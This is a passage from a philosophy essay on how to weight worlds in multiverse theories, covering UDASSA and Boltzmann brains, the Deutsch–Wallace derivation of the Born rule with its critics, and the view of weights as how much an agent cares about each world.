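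Matolcsi gave a bit-counting argument against this. Let $A$ be the number of atoms in a brain, about $10^{26}$, and suppose, very roughly, that drifting atoms form a given brain once in every $2^A$ arrangements. If the arrangements are numbered in order and given the same code as the row of walkers, those from number $2^A$ onwards, which include nearly all the Boltzmann brains, have a combined share of $2^{-A}$. But that code needs fewer than 2,000 bits to single out any point in the history of the observable universe, even on the Planck scale, the smallest that physicists usually consider. The infinitely many Boltzmann brains would therefore have practically no weight.

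A commenter found a mistake in this argument, and Matolcsi accepted the correction. A program can find the accidental copy without using its number, by finding the ordinary walker first and then searching the later chaos for the first exact match to her brain. That extra instruction might take only 20 bits, so the copy has about a millionth of her weight. Each further match takes more bits, and under the code used for the walkers, all the matches together still have about a millionth of her weight.

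The walker has thus gone from near-certainty that she is a Boltzmann brain to odds of a million to one against it. That is enough for her decision, because a brain that is about to dissolve can't use an umbrella. The accidental copies therefore add the same amount to the value of every option and cancel out. The weighting is less secure as a theory of what she should believe, because on some universal computers the search instruction would be so short that the accidental copy outweighed the original. She could at least test the prediction of the computer with Bigfoot built in by opening the door. Here, no observation could help her choose between computers, because the ordinary walker and her match have the same experiences by definition.

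The repaired theory adds a different defence, against Boltzmann brains in general. Some simple distributions spread their weight over a period so long that it is almost entirely chaos, and others cover only the first hundred billion years. Both kinds start with a reasonable amount of weight. But a typical Boltzmann brain experiences noise, because a brain with coherent memories of a road and a grey sky is a much rarer accident. The walker's orderly experience is therefore very strong evidence for the shorter distributions. This defence would not work against a distribution made specifically of matches to ordinary people, which is where the millionth comes from.

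One can accept this verdict on Boltzmann brains without believing in degrees of reality. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, also starts from the mathematics of short programs, but asks what an agent should believe she will experience next rather than what exists. He too concludes that nobody should ever bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are.

### Obelisks and printed worlds

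If a moment's weight depends on how easily a program can point to it, people can raise their own weight by becoming easier to point to. Matolcsi's example is a civilisation that builds the largest golden obelisk in the universe. Suppose there are about a billion civilisations. Specifying one by number takes 30 bits, but specifying it as "the one with the largest obelisk" might take only 15. Building the obelisk would then multiply the weight of everything that happens nearby by $2^{15}$, or 32,768, so a party around it would do as much good as 32,768 similar parties elsewhere.

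Every other civilisation would have the same incentive, and only one obelisk can be the largest. Matolcsi thinks that the first obelisks might do some good overall by drawing weight away from lifeless rock, but that the race would soon only move weight between civilisations while using up everyone's resources. Civilisations could agree to stop, but some would cheat. The obelisk is a joke, and he suspects the real contest would be over a calculation that is simple to describe but takes a lot of computing power, such as finding very late digits of pi. Penalising programs that take a long time to run, as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, would probably not prevent this. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so a civilisation that lived when the universe was half its present age would gain only one bit over a civilisation living now.

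A believer in reality fluid could accept all this and build obelisks. If the weights are facts, the party really does contain more existence, and other facts also depend on what people build. But the obelisk changes nothing about the people at the party. They think the same thoughts in the same number of brains, so the obelisk would not affect Mallah's measure, which counts conscious computations. The example is therefore evidence against description length as the objective quantity, but it leaves open whether some other objective quantity could work.

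In his second example, the inhabitants of a simple universe are running out of usable energy. They write a program for a better world, with endless time and resources, and include complete copies of their own minds. The program is enormously long, so its world has almost no weight, and they cannot run it because their own universe is finite. Instead, they print copies of its text across whole galaxies. Now a short program can generate their universe, find the most common text in it and run that text as a program. If the last two steps take 50 bits, the new world has $2^{-50}$ times the weight of the old one, a vastly larger fraction than before the printing. The printing has apparently made the new world, and their lives in it, far more real, even though nobody in their universe runs the program.

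Matolcsi reasonably calls this silly. The obvious defence is to exclude programs that treat text found inside a world as instructions, but a universal computer can run any program, so the exclusion needs a justification. Excluding them because they lead to absurd results means choosing the weights by judgement. That is awkward for someone who regards the weights as facts, though not for someone who regards them as expressing how much she cares about each world.

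### Whether anyone could detect reality fluid

Matolcsi also objects that no observation could reveal how reality fluid is distributed. If the far side of his room had very little of it, he could walk across and notice nothing. The most he could infer is that his present moment probably has a lot, and a single moment is little to generalise from. He doubts even that inference. Reality fluid might be concentrated in worlds with seven dimensions of space, whose inhabitants simulate three-dimensional worlds like ours. Our experience would then be evidence about their interests. A person in a low-measure moment may also be able to affect later high-measure moments, and if she assumes that her own moment has high measure, she may choose badly for all of them.

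This objection is too strong when applied to quantum branches. Suppose physicists repeat the experiment ten thousand times with amplitudes 0.6 and 0.8. If branch weight is squared amplitude, nearly all the weight lies in branches where the first outcome occurs about 36 per cent of the time. If it is plain amplitude, nearly all the weight lies in branches where the figure is about 43 per cent. Physicists find results that match squared amplitude, which is good evidence for that measure over the other if we assume that we are probably in a high-measure branch. But the results can't support that assumption, because there are also branches where the figure is 43 per cent, and people there see exactly what they would see if plain amplitude were the true measure.

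There is no comparable experiment between separate worlds, and UDASSA can even rule out some discoveries in advance. A halting oracle is a device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no computer can do this, so no program generates a world that contains one, and such worlds have a measure of zero. Evidence cannot raise that measure, because multiplying zero by anything still gives zero. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, wrote that we should not base a theory of the multiverse on this measure unless we are absolutely certain that halting oracles cannot exist. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, worried that people would program the theory into an AI, which would then reject uncomputable phenomena whatever it observed. He concluded that the theory was flawed but could be a step towards a more general account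 of rationality. According to *UDASSA*, a wiki page on its history, he later gave it up for an approach centred on decisions.

### Whether people in low-measure worlds count for less

Every version of the view also faces a moral objection. Most people who care about strangers think a life is worth no less for being far away, because distance is not part of what the person is. Measure seems like distance in this respect. A woman in a low-measure branch has the same body, hopes and pains as her counterpart in a high-measure one, so treating her pain as less important looks like prejudice.

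Mallah's account contains a reply, because it defines measure as how much of a person there is, which is separate from how much she is worth. A rescuer who saves a thousand strangers before saving one does not think the one is worth less than any of the others. Likewise, an agent can value everyone equally and still give priority to the branch with more of them in it. Matolcsi remarks that even if reality fluid existed, it would be up to each agent whether to care about it. That is true, but the amount of it would still be a fact, just as a city's population is a fact even if an agent ignores it.

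Even if measure is an amount of consciousness, people in low-measure branches need not feel things faintly, because amount is different from intensity. If someone made a second copy of the walker with an identical headache, there would be twice as much pain, but neither walker would feel any worse. We are almost certainly in a low-measure branch ourselves, since repeated branching soon makes every weight minute. The fact that our headaches still hurt as much as ever is therefore not evidence against treating measure as an amount of consciousness.

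The strength of the reply depends on whether measure really counts people. In an endless space it can, if a region's share reflects how many copies of a person it contains. For quantum branches, the reply relies on the count of computations that Mallah could not supply. The reply looks weakest for UDASSA. The row of walkers contains exactly one walker 1 and one walker 1,000, and the first has 262,144 times the weight only because her address is shorter. Finney suggested imagining infinitely many computers running all possible programs, where each thing's measure is the fraction of them that output it. If those computers existed, there really would be 262,144 copies of the first walker for each copy of the other. But if they are only a way to picture the mathematics, the extra copies are imaginary too, and the charge of prejudice stands.

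A thought experiment about computers shows how much we must accept if we adopt this reply. Suppose a machine two atoms thick runs a simulation of a person, and either layer could run it alone. Defenders of UDASSA have argued that she has twice the measure she would have on a machine one atom thick, because a program can locate her in either layer. An advantage of this view is that nothing morally important happens at the moment the layers lose contact. But suppose she must choose between moving to a machine one atom thick and tossing a coin, where heads leaves her where she is and tails switches her off for good. Each option halves her expected measure, so if measure is what matters, she should be indifferent. Yet on the thin machine she would carry on with her life and notice no change. A defender could reply that the shortest program follows the computation as a whole and ignores the number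 of layers, in which case thickness makes no difference and she should obviously move. Whether she has reason to avoid the coin toss would then depend on which program is shorter, and she has no way to find out.

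## Weights as a requirement of rational choice among quantum branches

Mallah could not show that a branch with more weight contains more consciousness. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch proposed an argument that does not depend on this claim. Suppose the walker knows that every outcome of a quantum measurement will occur in some branch, and knows the branch weights. Deutsch argued that if she is rational, she must still maximise expected utility, with the branch weights in place of probabilities. The philosopher David Wallace rebuilt the argument on weaker assumptions in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2005). If the argument works, it is irrational to ignore branch weights, whatever they measure.

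### What probability means when everything happens

Wallace compares the Born rule with a rule that the "sqwerdleflunkicity" of an outcome equals its branch weight. That rule is useless because nobody knows what the word means, and "probability" may be just as meaningless if every outcome is certain to occur. The argument defines "probability" through bets. The walker regards two outcomes as equally likely if she doesn't mind which of them a prize depends on. She regards a third outcome as twice as likely as either of these if she would exchange a bet on one of them for a bet on the third only at odds of two to one. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage used this method for a single world, where people with different odds can all be rational. Deutsch and Wallace claim that among quantum branches only one set of odds is rational.

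One way to make sense of betting on outcomes that will all occur is that the walker will have several successors, all continuations of her, and her bets divide money among them. Another is that she will become one of these people and can't know which. Hilary Greaves rejects this uncertainty and takes the proof to be about how much the walker cares for each successor. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, defends the uncertainty. If the walker closes her eyes during the measurement, there will soon be two people with closed eyes, and neither will know which result is in front of her.

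He adds that she should behave as if she were uncertain, whether or not she is. Anything she does before the split will affect all her successors, so preparing for one outcome leaves the successors who face other outcomes less prepared. Her best plan is to spread her resources, as people do when they buy insurance. The umbrella is a small insurance policy, and she is supposed to use the weights to decide whether it is worth taking.

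### The proof on an example

A device measures a particle, and the two outcomes, up and down, each have a branch weight of 1/2. The walker can choose a ticket that pays a thousand dollars if the particle goes up or one that pays the same if it goes down. She wants the money and doesn't care which way the particle goes. Switching tickets only swaps the prizes between the two branches.

Now suppose that, a moment after paying out, the device erases every trace of which way the particle went and which ticket she held. With either ticket, there is now a branch of weight 1/2 in which she has the money and one of weight 1/2 in which she doesn't, so the two choices have led to the same physical state. They differed only for a fraction of a second, when she couldn't have spent the money anyway, so she should be indifferent between them. She doesn't mind the erasure, because she never cared about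 the record. She should therefore be indifferent between the tickets even if the device erases nothing, which means up and down are equally likely.

No real device could remove every trace, since some information would survive in the air or the walls. Wallace answers that in many possible end states, the traces are too scattered for the person choosing to notice. She has no preference among those states, so it doesn't matter which one results.

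If up has a weight of 2/3 and down has a weight of 1/3, swapping the prizes matters. She has the money in branches with a combined weight of 2/3 if she holds the up ticket, but only 1/3 if she holds the down ticket. Erasing the record doesn't remove this difference, because nothing that happens within a branch afterwards can change its total weight.

To compare these outcomes, she can split the up branch. If the particle goes up, the device makes another measurement with two equally weighted results, left and right. This gives three branches, up-left, up-right and down, each with a weight of 1/3. Because the swapping argument works for any two branches of equal weight, all three are equally likely. Up contains two of them, so it is twice as likely as down.

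The same method works for any weights that are fractions. If the weights are 3/7 and 4/7, the walker divides the first branch into three parts and the second into four. An outcome with an irrational weight is more likely than any outcome with a smaller fractional weight and less likely than any with a larger one, so its probability can have only one value. Wallace has to assume, as an idealisation, that a suitable measurement exists for every set of weights.

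The result can change what she should do. Suppose one option is worth 9 to her in the up branch and nothing in the down branch, while a second is worth 15 in the down branch and nothing in the up branch. With weights of 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down, the options are worth 6 and 5, so she should take the first. If she weighted the branches equally, the options would be worth 4.5 and 7.5, so the second would be the better choice.

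### The assumptions behind each step

Deutsch's original proof swaps the prizes without erasing anything. It relies on *measurement neutrality*, the principle that when the walker bets on a measurement, she only needs to know the system, its state and the quantity she measures. Physicists can often describe a single process in two ways. If they pass particles through a magnetic field that rotates their spins, and then measure the spins, they can count the field as part of either the preparation or the measurement. The choice makes no physical difference. Which outcome they label "up" is also a convention. A rational agent shouldn't change her bets because of these choices of description, and Deutsch uses this to show that outcomes of equal weight are equally likely.

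Physicists rely on measurement neutrality all the time, but Wallace grants that one of their reasons is the Born rule itself, which gives the probability of a result from the state and the quantity measured. Using the principle to prove the Born rule therefore risks being circular, so he offers the version with erasure, which does not assume measurement neutrality.

*Branching indifference* is the principle that the walker shouldn't mind a split that brings none of her successors any reward or punishment. The proof uses it when she divides the up branch into two parts. If the split changed how much she cared about that branch, the three-branch calculation would not apply to the original bet. The principle also covers the splits that erasing a record would cause.

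The principle follows easily if she thinks of herself as uncertain which successor she will become. Wallace imagines a measuring device with a hidden part that displays a random number from one to a million, but only if the result is heads. This gives her a million successors who see heads for each one who sees tails. But if she is uncertain which one she will become, the hidden part only adds uncertainty about a number that doesn't interest her. The principle is less obvious if she thinks of her successors as a group of people, because she might care whether there is one of them or a million. Someone who counts branches equally will reject the principle, because under that rule splitting a branch in two doubles its importance. The proof begs the question against such a person unless there is an independent reason not to count branches.

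The remaining assumption is consistency over time, which became an explicit axiom in Wallace's formal proof of 2009. As the physicist J. Finkelstein paraphrases it in *Has the Born rule been proven?* (2009), the walker must not prefer one later arrangement to another if none of her successors would prefer it in their own branches. If, in addition, at least one successor prefers the other arrangement, the walker must prefer that one too. The proof uses this axiom whenever it moves from her successors' attitudes to her own. For example, her successor in the up branch won't mind a further split, so she shouldn't mind it beforehand. The same reasoning applies to erasing the record.

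Consistency over time counts against Albert's rule of multiplying branch weight by body mass. Suppose two branches have equal weight, and the walker will be heavier in one of them until both successors settle at the same mass. The rule at first favours a prize in the branch where she is heavier, but later gives the branches equal importance. Her bet would depend on whether she compared the branches before or after her mass changed, even if none of her successors cared about the change. Mallah regarded someone who follows this rule as merely misinformed, but if Wallace is right, that person would also be irrational.

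### Counting every branch equally

The obvious alternative to weighting branches is counting them. If a measurement has two outcomes, there are two branches, and each gets probability one half. Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he keeps online but may no longer endorse, argues that this rule contradicts itself. In a universe with branches but no weights, the swapping argument gives every branch in a single split the same probability. Suppose one coin flip splits the world into heads and tails, and another flip then splits only the heads branch. This produces three branches, which a single three-way split could also have produced.

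| How the branches form | Heads, then heads | Heads, then tails | Tails | Total for heads first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flip after another | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A single three-way split | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Once the records are gone, the same three branches exist in both cases. A ticket that pays if the first result is heads should therefore be worth the same in both, but the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 in one case and 2/3 in the other. Weights avoid this problem because a branch's weight equals the total weight of the branches it later splits into. If the three final branches each have a weight of 1/3, heads and tails cannot both have a weight of 1/2.

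One could instead count only the final branches, which gives heads two thirds in both cases, but then the agent's odds on the first flip would depend on whether anybody flips a coin later. And if branching continues for as long as the universe does, she can never reach a final set of branches to count.

Wallace also objects that counting is impossible in practice, because the walker would have to keep track of every radioactive decay around her. He compares it to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nobody could act on such a wish, so it is doubtful that anyone really has it. This objection is weaker, because the walker can reasonably care about the effects of her choices over the next thousand years even though she can't calculate them all.

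Wallace's best reply is that branches have no definite number. They form through *decoherence*, in which contact with surroundings such as air and light almost completely stops different parts of the wavefunction from interfering with each other. Some interference always remains, so the number of branches depends on how much of it we ignore. Wallace says that lowering the limit on ignored interference from $10^{-10^{10}}$ to nine tenths of that could drastically change the number of branches, although it makes no practical difference to anything else. The combined weight of the rainy branches would hardly change. Similarly, a field has a definite area, but the number of plots in it depends on how we divide it.

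This is a good reason to accept branching indifference, since the walker can hardly care about a number that depends on an arbitrary choice of description, but it doesn't explain why she should care about weight instead. Wallace argues that weight, which nothing can erase, is the only difference between two bets that could matter. Anything she cares about within a branch is already part of its utility, the device can erase anything she doesn't care about, and further splits are irrelevant.

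Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, worries about this answer because it is odd to believe in a vast number of worlds and also deny that their number means anything. He agrees that the old way of counting fails, but proposes dividing the branches into parts of equal amplitude before counting them.

For example, if two branches have amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, we can divide both into parts of amplitude 0.1. Amplitudes of separate branches combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so $n$ parts of amplitude 0.1 have a combined amplitude of $0.1\sqrt{n}$. The first branch therefore has 36 parts and the second has 64, a ratio that matches the Born rule. Halving the amplitude of each part quadruples the number of parts in each branch, so the ratio stays the same.

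Saunders models his rule on the way Ludwig Boltzmann counted the possible states of a gas, a procedure that Planck, Bose, Einstein and Dirac also used in a special case. The rule is a further argument for branch weights and explains where the squaring comes from, but it assumes that parts of equal amplitude should count equally. Someone who doubts that amplitude matters, and who would count a branch of amplitude 0.6 and a branch of amplitude 0.8 as one each, has no reason to accept that assumption.

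### People who refuse to follow the weights

Another way to test the axioms is to look for people who seem rational but disobey them. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics*, a philosophy blog post, objects that the proof allows people to care only about what they receive. The walker might also care how she received it, for instance whether the process killed her family. A commenter replies that Wallace can count all such lasting effects as part of the prize. The proof ignores only events that leave no trace. If somebody killed the walker's family, tossed a coin, and then restored everyone to perfect health with no memory of what had happened, Wallace would have to say that this was no worse than just tossing the coin, and many people would disagree. But in an ordinary bet, the erased event is the path of a particle, and nobody minds which way it went.

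Finkelstein describes a character called the Egalitarian, who wants his successors to do about equally well. He prefers a game that pays $2 in one branch and $3 in another to a game that pays $1 and $4. If the branches have equal weight, both games average $2.50, so the Born rule gives him no reason to prefer either. His preference can violate consistency over time, but it seems perfectly rational, like that of a grandfather who wants his grandchildren to be equally well off although each of his children cares only about their own child. Huw Price raises a related objection, based on preferences about the multiverse as a whole.

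Wallace accepts that isolated violations of consistency might be rational, but argues that nobody could act if such violations were widespread, because agents branch trillions of times a second. Finkelstein answers that nobody makes decisions trillions of times a second. He adds that someone who follows the Born rule cares about the weights of her successors' branches, a concern her successors don't share, and that hardly anyone knows the weight of the branch they live in.

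Wallace had considered this problem himself. He imagined a detector that displays the weight of its branch, and asked why anyone would care about the reading. He concluded that no such detector is possible in quantum theory. We can always divide branches further, so the walker doesn't live in one branch with a definite weight, and only descriptions such as "it is raining here" have weights. Even without such a detector, her successor in the rain doesn't care how much weight that description has. But the same is true of ordinary chance. Someone who is already wet no longer cares whether the forecast gave a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of rain, though she had good reason to care before she left home.

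Another of Finkelstein's characters, the Stoic, satisfies all of Wallace's axioms but violates the Born rule. He always expects to end up in whichever branch is best for him. He knows that particles occasionally pass through barriers, so he thinks that every game leads to some branch in which he gets all the money in the universe. The weight of that branch might be $10^{-100}$, but he can never be certain that it is zero. He therefore expects the same prize from every game and is indifferent between them.

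The Stoic is obviously foolish, but it is hard to say why without assuming the Born rule, which the proof was supposed to establish. We want to tell him that a branch with a weight of $10^{-100}$ is too unlikely to plan for, but that relies on the Born rule. Finkelstein concludes that Wallace needs another axiom to exclude the Stoic, and that the main reason for adopting it would be to make the proof work.

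### Weights that do nothing

In *One world versus many*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2009) uses toy models to argue that branch weights can exist without guiding either choices or the testing of theories. In a model of this kind, a computer runs a simulated world with a button. Whenever someone presses it, the computer replaces the world with two copies, one in which she sees a 0 and one in which she sees a 1. It also writes "2/3" for the first copy and "1/3" for the second in a file that affects nothing else.

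If the woman who presses the button learned about the file, she would have no reason to care twice as much about her successor who sees a 0. She also could not discover the numbers by experiment. After ten presses, there are 1,024 copies, one for each possible sequence of results. If the computer had swapped the numbers, the same 1,024 copies would exist and have the same experiences.

Kent's conclusion is clearly right for this model. It shows that numbers that add up correctly are not enough, so Deutsch and Wallace need to explain what is different about quantum weights. One difference is that we can count the copies in the computer, so the woman is free to reject branching indifference and care about how many successors she has. If Wallace is right about decoherence, people in a quantum world do not have that option. Another difference is that quantum branches are patterns in the wavefunction,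 and physicists cannot describe the wavefunction without the mathematics that gives the weights, so the weights are not an extra label.

These differences help with choice more than with testing theories. Wallace argues that a rational agent expects to see high-weight results. If she then sees a result that has a high weight under one theory and a low weight under another, she should become more confident in the first theory. People in low-weight branches will draw the wrong conclusion, but he thinks rational agents need not worry about low-weight situations.

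This is reasonable if she is uncertain which successor she will become. If she is only dividing money among people who will all exist, it isn't clear why the results that high-weight successors see are better evidence, since a rule for sharing money is not in itself a reason to believe a theory. Physicists accept quantum theory because of the results they have seen, so many-worlds theory has to explain why those results are evidence for it.

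### Is ordinary chance any better?

Defenders often reply that nobody has justified relying on ordinary chance either. If a bent coin in a single world has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, most people think we should be twice as confident of heads as of tails. This follows from the *Principal Principle*, which says that our credence in an outcome should match its chance when we know it. Saunders points out that theories of chance have rarely explained why this principle is true. Defining chance as a long-run frequency doesn't help, because a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row. We can say only that this is very improbable, which is itself a claim about chance.

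The misled people in low-weight branches also have equivalents in a single world. With enough people on Earth, someone will be struck by lightning several times and conclude that somebody is out to get them. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011) make this kind of reply to Kent in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, arguing that his worries about many worlds also apply to a single world and that his proposed single-world alternative to probability theory has its own conceptual problems.

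At most, this reply shows that both sides have a problem. As Wallace says, it is little comfort to believers in many worlds if everyone else's theory of probability is equally incoherent. The two cases also differ in an important way, because nobody lives through tails when a coin lands heads in a single world, whereas a real person in the down branch goes without the money when the walker bets on the up branch. It is fair to ask why that person should count for less.

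Saunders and Wallace think that many-worlds theory can explain chance better than a single-world theory can. We say that each face of a die has a chance of 1/6 because the die is symmetrical. In a single world, only one face will land upwards, which breaks the symmetry. Wallace therefore thinks that his argument would be absurd in a single world, since someone who knew that a particle would go up would want the ticket that pays if it goes up, even if up and down had equal weight. In a branching world both outcomes occur, so there is no such fact to know, and the symmetry can determine the odds.

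This is a surprising advantage of the many-worlds view, since critics usually regard probability as its greatest weakness. The argument is most convincing for branches of equal weight. Its extension to unequal weights depends on branching indifference and consistency over time, which the critics reject.

### Where the argument applies

Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to weights that the walker knows, and she still needs ordinary credences for her uncertainty about the present state of the air. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 in each of two states of the air, one that leads to rain in 90 per cent of branches by weight and one that leads to rain in 30 per cent. Her overall figure for rain is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Deutsch and Wallace can explain how she should use the two percentages, but she has to base the two credences on her evidence about the weather.

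The argument assigns no weights to separate mathematical worlds. It starts with an agent who has one past and several successors, and it compares two bets by letting the branches evolve into the same physical state. Separate mathematical worlds share no past, so no agent faces a split between them and decides how to divide prizes among them. No physical process can swap prizes between them or erase the difference afterwards. Branching alone is also not enough. Wallace found that his principles contradict one another in a universe with frequent branching but no weights, and he concludes that no choice there would be rational.

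A mathematical structure can contain its own wavefunction, and the argument would then apply to the branches inside it. If two such structures both exist, and it rains in 90 per cent of the branches in one and 30 per cent in the other, the walker has the right probability of rain within each, but she still has to decide how much each structure counts before she can combine them.

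## Weights as how much an agent cares about each world

The walker still has to decide how much each of two separate structures counts. No physical process can settle that, so perhaps she has to supply the number herself. On this view, the number is a *caring weight*, which is how much she values what happens in one world relative to the same thing happening in another. If she gives one world twice the weight of another, one soaking in the first is as bad to her as two in the second. Hilary Greaves defended a version of this view for quantum branches, and writers on philosophy forums applied it to all possible worlds.

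### Caring about one's future branches

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that the walker has nothing to be uncertain about before a measurement, even about her own future. The walker already knows that she will split and what each successor will see. Some philosophers think she can still wonder which successor she will become, but Greaves thinks that once the physics is specified, there is no further fact about which of them is the walker.

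This seems to leave nothing for decision theory to do, since it is a theory of choice under uncertainty. Greaves replies that someone with a single future plans for it because she cares about it, and the same reasons should lead someone with many futures to care about all of them. Her choices will help some successors at the expense of others, so she has to decide how much each one counts. The numbers in Deutsch and Wallace's theorem then measure how much she now cares about each future branch. If the number for the rainy branches is 0.6, then 60 per cent of her concern for her future goes to them. For Greaves, whether to call this number a probability is a matter of terminology.

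But the reinterpretation makes measurement neutrality, one of the assumptions in Deutsch's proof, less plausible. Measurement neutrality implies that if two devices measure the same quantity on the same state and pay the same prizes, the walker should not mind which one she bets on. That is plausible if she is uncertain which successor she will become, because the choice of device affects neither what she might win nor, it seems, her chances of winning it. If she instead cares about a group of successors, the choice could matter because it affects who is in the group.

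Wallace's device with the hidden random number, for example, measures the same thing as an ordinary device, but it produces a million successors after heads, and someone who cares about her successors as individuals could reasonably mind that. Greaves sees little prospect of justifying measurement neutrality once we give up the uncertainty.

Greaves agrees with Wallace that branches have no definite number, which is a good reason not to count them. It doesn't follow that the walker must care about them in proportion to branch weight. Greaves thinks we should accept that requirement as a basic principle of rationality, without deriving it from anything else. The theorem then shows that people who accept the principle have coherent attitudes, but it gives doubters no reason to accept it. Greaves doesn't consider this much of an objection to many-worlds theory. That seems fair, since most people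 also accept the Principal Principle about ordinary chance without a proof, but it means giving up Deutsch's original ambition to derive the principle.

On Greaves's account, a branch's weight measures how much an agent should care about it, so an agent who cared mainly about low-weight branches would be irrational. Separate mathematical worlds have no branch weights between them, so this rule does not apply to them, and the agent seems free to care about each one as much as she likes.

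### Caring about all possible worlds

The freedom to choose the weights attracted Wei Dai. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, he objects that any starting weights look arbitrary, but this objection is weaker if the weights are values. Someone who cares more about her own children than about other people's doesn't have to derive that preference from a state of total ignorance. Dai would therefore leave the choice of weights to moral philosophers, who already study what people should value.

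He also thought that caring weights suited a theory he was developing, now called *updateless decision theory*. On the usual account, the walker sees a grey sky, becomes more confident of rain, and then chooses. On Dai's account, she chooses a complete plan, such as "carry the umbrella if the sky is grey and leave it if the sky is blue", and judges the plan by its effects in all the worlds she cares about. When she sees the grey sky, she uses it only to pick which part of the plan to carry out, and she still cares about each world as much as she did before.

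In 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant went further and dropped the idea of existence. He imagined a conversation about creatures who have evolved inside a simple simulation, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. One speaker hopes that the creatures will survive a coming disaster, though she will never find out. She is then told that the operators have cancelled the simulation, but she goes on hoping. It doesn't matter to her whether the creatures' world "really exists", because the rule determines what happens to them whether or not a computer works it out. She cares less only when she hears that the rule takes millions of bits to describe, because she thinks simple worlds matter more.

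Someone with these preferences makes the same decisions as someone who thinks simple worlds are more real, because both multiply the value of what happens in a world by the same number. She also behaves as though she expects an orderly future. She prepares for rain and not for a shower of pumpkins, because her actions matter more to her in worlds where clouds produce rain. Garrabrant doesn't accept that it is a remarkable coincidence for her to find herself in an orderly world, because a coincidence has to be unlikely according to some measure, and he doesn't believe there is an objective one.

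In *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, Benya (2014) supposes that our physicists discover a simple law that fits every experiment, and that in another world the same law holds except that something once intervened to stop orchids from evolving. The physicists there would run the same experiments and conclude that the simple law had produced their world. They would be wrong, because the law alone produces a world with orchids. Our own world could contain a similar exception that we haven't noticed. Benya thinks it probably does, because there are many ways to interfere with a simple world and only one way to leave it alone.

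Garrabrant can accept this and still tell the walker to trust the simple law. If everyone in her position trusts it, things go well in the simple world, which she cares about most. Benya agrees that this consequence doesn't refute Garrabrant's view. But it is a strange reason to carry an umbrella, because the walker would be acting on an assumption that is probably false in her own world for the sake of a counterpart in a world where it is true.

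The view also seems unfair to people in complicated worlds, who have the same hopes and pains as people in simple ones. Critics called caring less about them "physics racism". Garrabrant replied by treating every infinite string of bits as a separate world. A ten-bit program ignores whatever comes after its tenth bit, so every string that begins with those ten bits produces the same events. One string in 1,024 begins this way, whereas only about one in a million begins with any particular twenty-bit program. Someone who cares equally about every string therefore cares roughly a thousand times more about what the shorter program produces. Garrabrant said this was the closest he could come to caring about all worlds equally.

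The reply is ingenious, but it counts two strings as separate worlds even when they differ only in bits the program never reads, and which world a string corresponds to depends on the choice of universal computer. So "equal concern" still depends on the same arbitrary choices as before. Garrabrant could answer that these choices are part of his values, but someone who felt the original weights were unfair has little reason to find them fairer when they are described this way.

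### Why not care only about the worlds where you win?

If the weights are up to the walker, she could apparently make her life much easier by changing them. A commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* complained that the simplicity prior allows horrible things to happen to people, such as being killed. The commenter asked why, if there is no fact about which world is real, we shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior on which everything works out.

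Dai replied that people actually also want things to go well in worlds that don't already suit them. He compared adopting the cheerful weights to changing one's utility function so that every outcome has infinite utility. Someone who did this would count every outcome as a success without achieving anything she had wanted before the change. This is a good answer to anyone considering adopting the cheerful weights. Similarly, a drug that stopped a mother caring about her sick child would make her worry less, but she has good reason to refuse it because it does nothing for the child.

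The objector still asked why anyone should give special attention to simple worlds, when there are infinitely many worlds where people get what they want without effort, and others where success depends on how much of their skin is covered in red paint. Dai asked in reply whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if somebody gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If you would carry on much as before, he suggested, you must already care more about simple worlds.

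Suppose a ticket costs two dollars and pays a million, and the walker gives a ten-millionth of her total weight to the worlds where it wins. The ticket is then worth ten cents to her, so she should keep her money. If she instead gives half of her total weight to those worlds, the ticket is worth half a million dollars, and she should buy it. In both cases, she maximises expected utility given her weights.

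The objector called the lottery test a good point. It does suggest that most people don't have wishful weights, but they might also carry on as before out of habit, or because they never quite believed the argument that all worlds are real. An unusual person could really care mainly about worlds where her ticket wins. Dai's reply explains why the rest of us shouldn't switch to wishful weights, but it doesn't show that she is making a mistake by having them. On his view, telling her that she will almost certainly lose her money only means that she will lose it in the worlds that the rest of us care about.

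The objector's remaining doubt was about "what 'I' would actually experience". The objector remembered a world that had always behaved as the simplicity prior would predict, where wishing for a thousand dollars didn't make the money appear. These memories seem to be a good reason to expect more of the same, but someone would have identical memories in a possible world that has been orderly until today and will grant every wish from tomorrow. We ignore that world only because we already give it very little weight. This problem is not unique to caring weights, since nobody has justified learning from experience without assuming that the future will resemble the past. But most people think that someone who expects wishes to come true is wrong about something, and it is hard to explain what on the caring view. This is probably why *PSA*, a later forum post, describes the view as "a bit unmotivated",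 because our probabilities shouldn't depend entirely on our preferences.

### A teapot between Mars and Jupiter

Commenting on Benya's post, kokotajlod made a related complaint. If a theory makes awkward predictions, its defenders can always say that they care most about the worlds where those predictions don't matter. Suppose someone believes that everything physically possible happens somewhere, and also that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. When challenged, she says that infinitely many of her copies live in solar systems with such a teapot, and that these are the copies she cares about. If this defence is allowed, Garrabrant's theory gets no support from the fact that it leads to ordinary behaviour, because any theory can be made to do the same.

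Kokotajlod also doubted that Garrabrant really valued simplicity. Before Garrabrant knew about the problem of weighting worlds, he would probably have thought that every world mattered equally. If someone proved that simple worlds have more objective measure, he would happily go back to valuing all worlds equally, because the measure would already give simple worlds more weight. This suggests that he adopted the preference because his theory required it.

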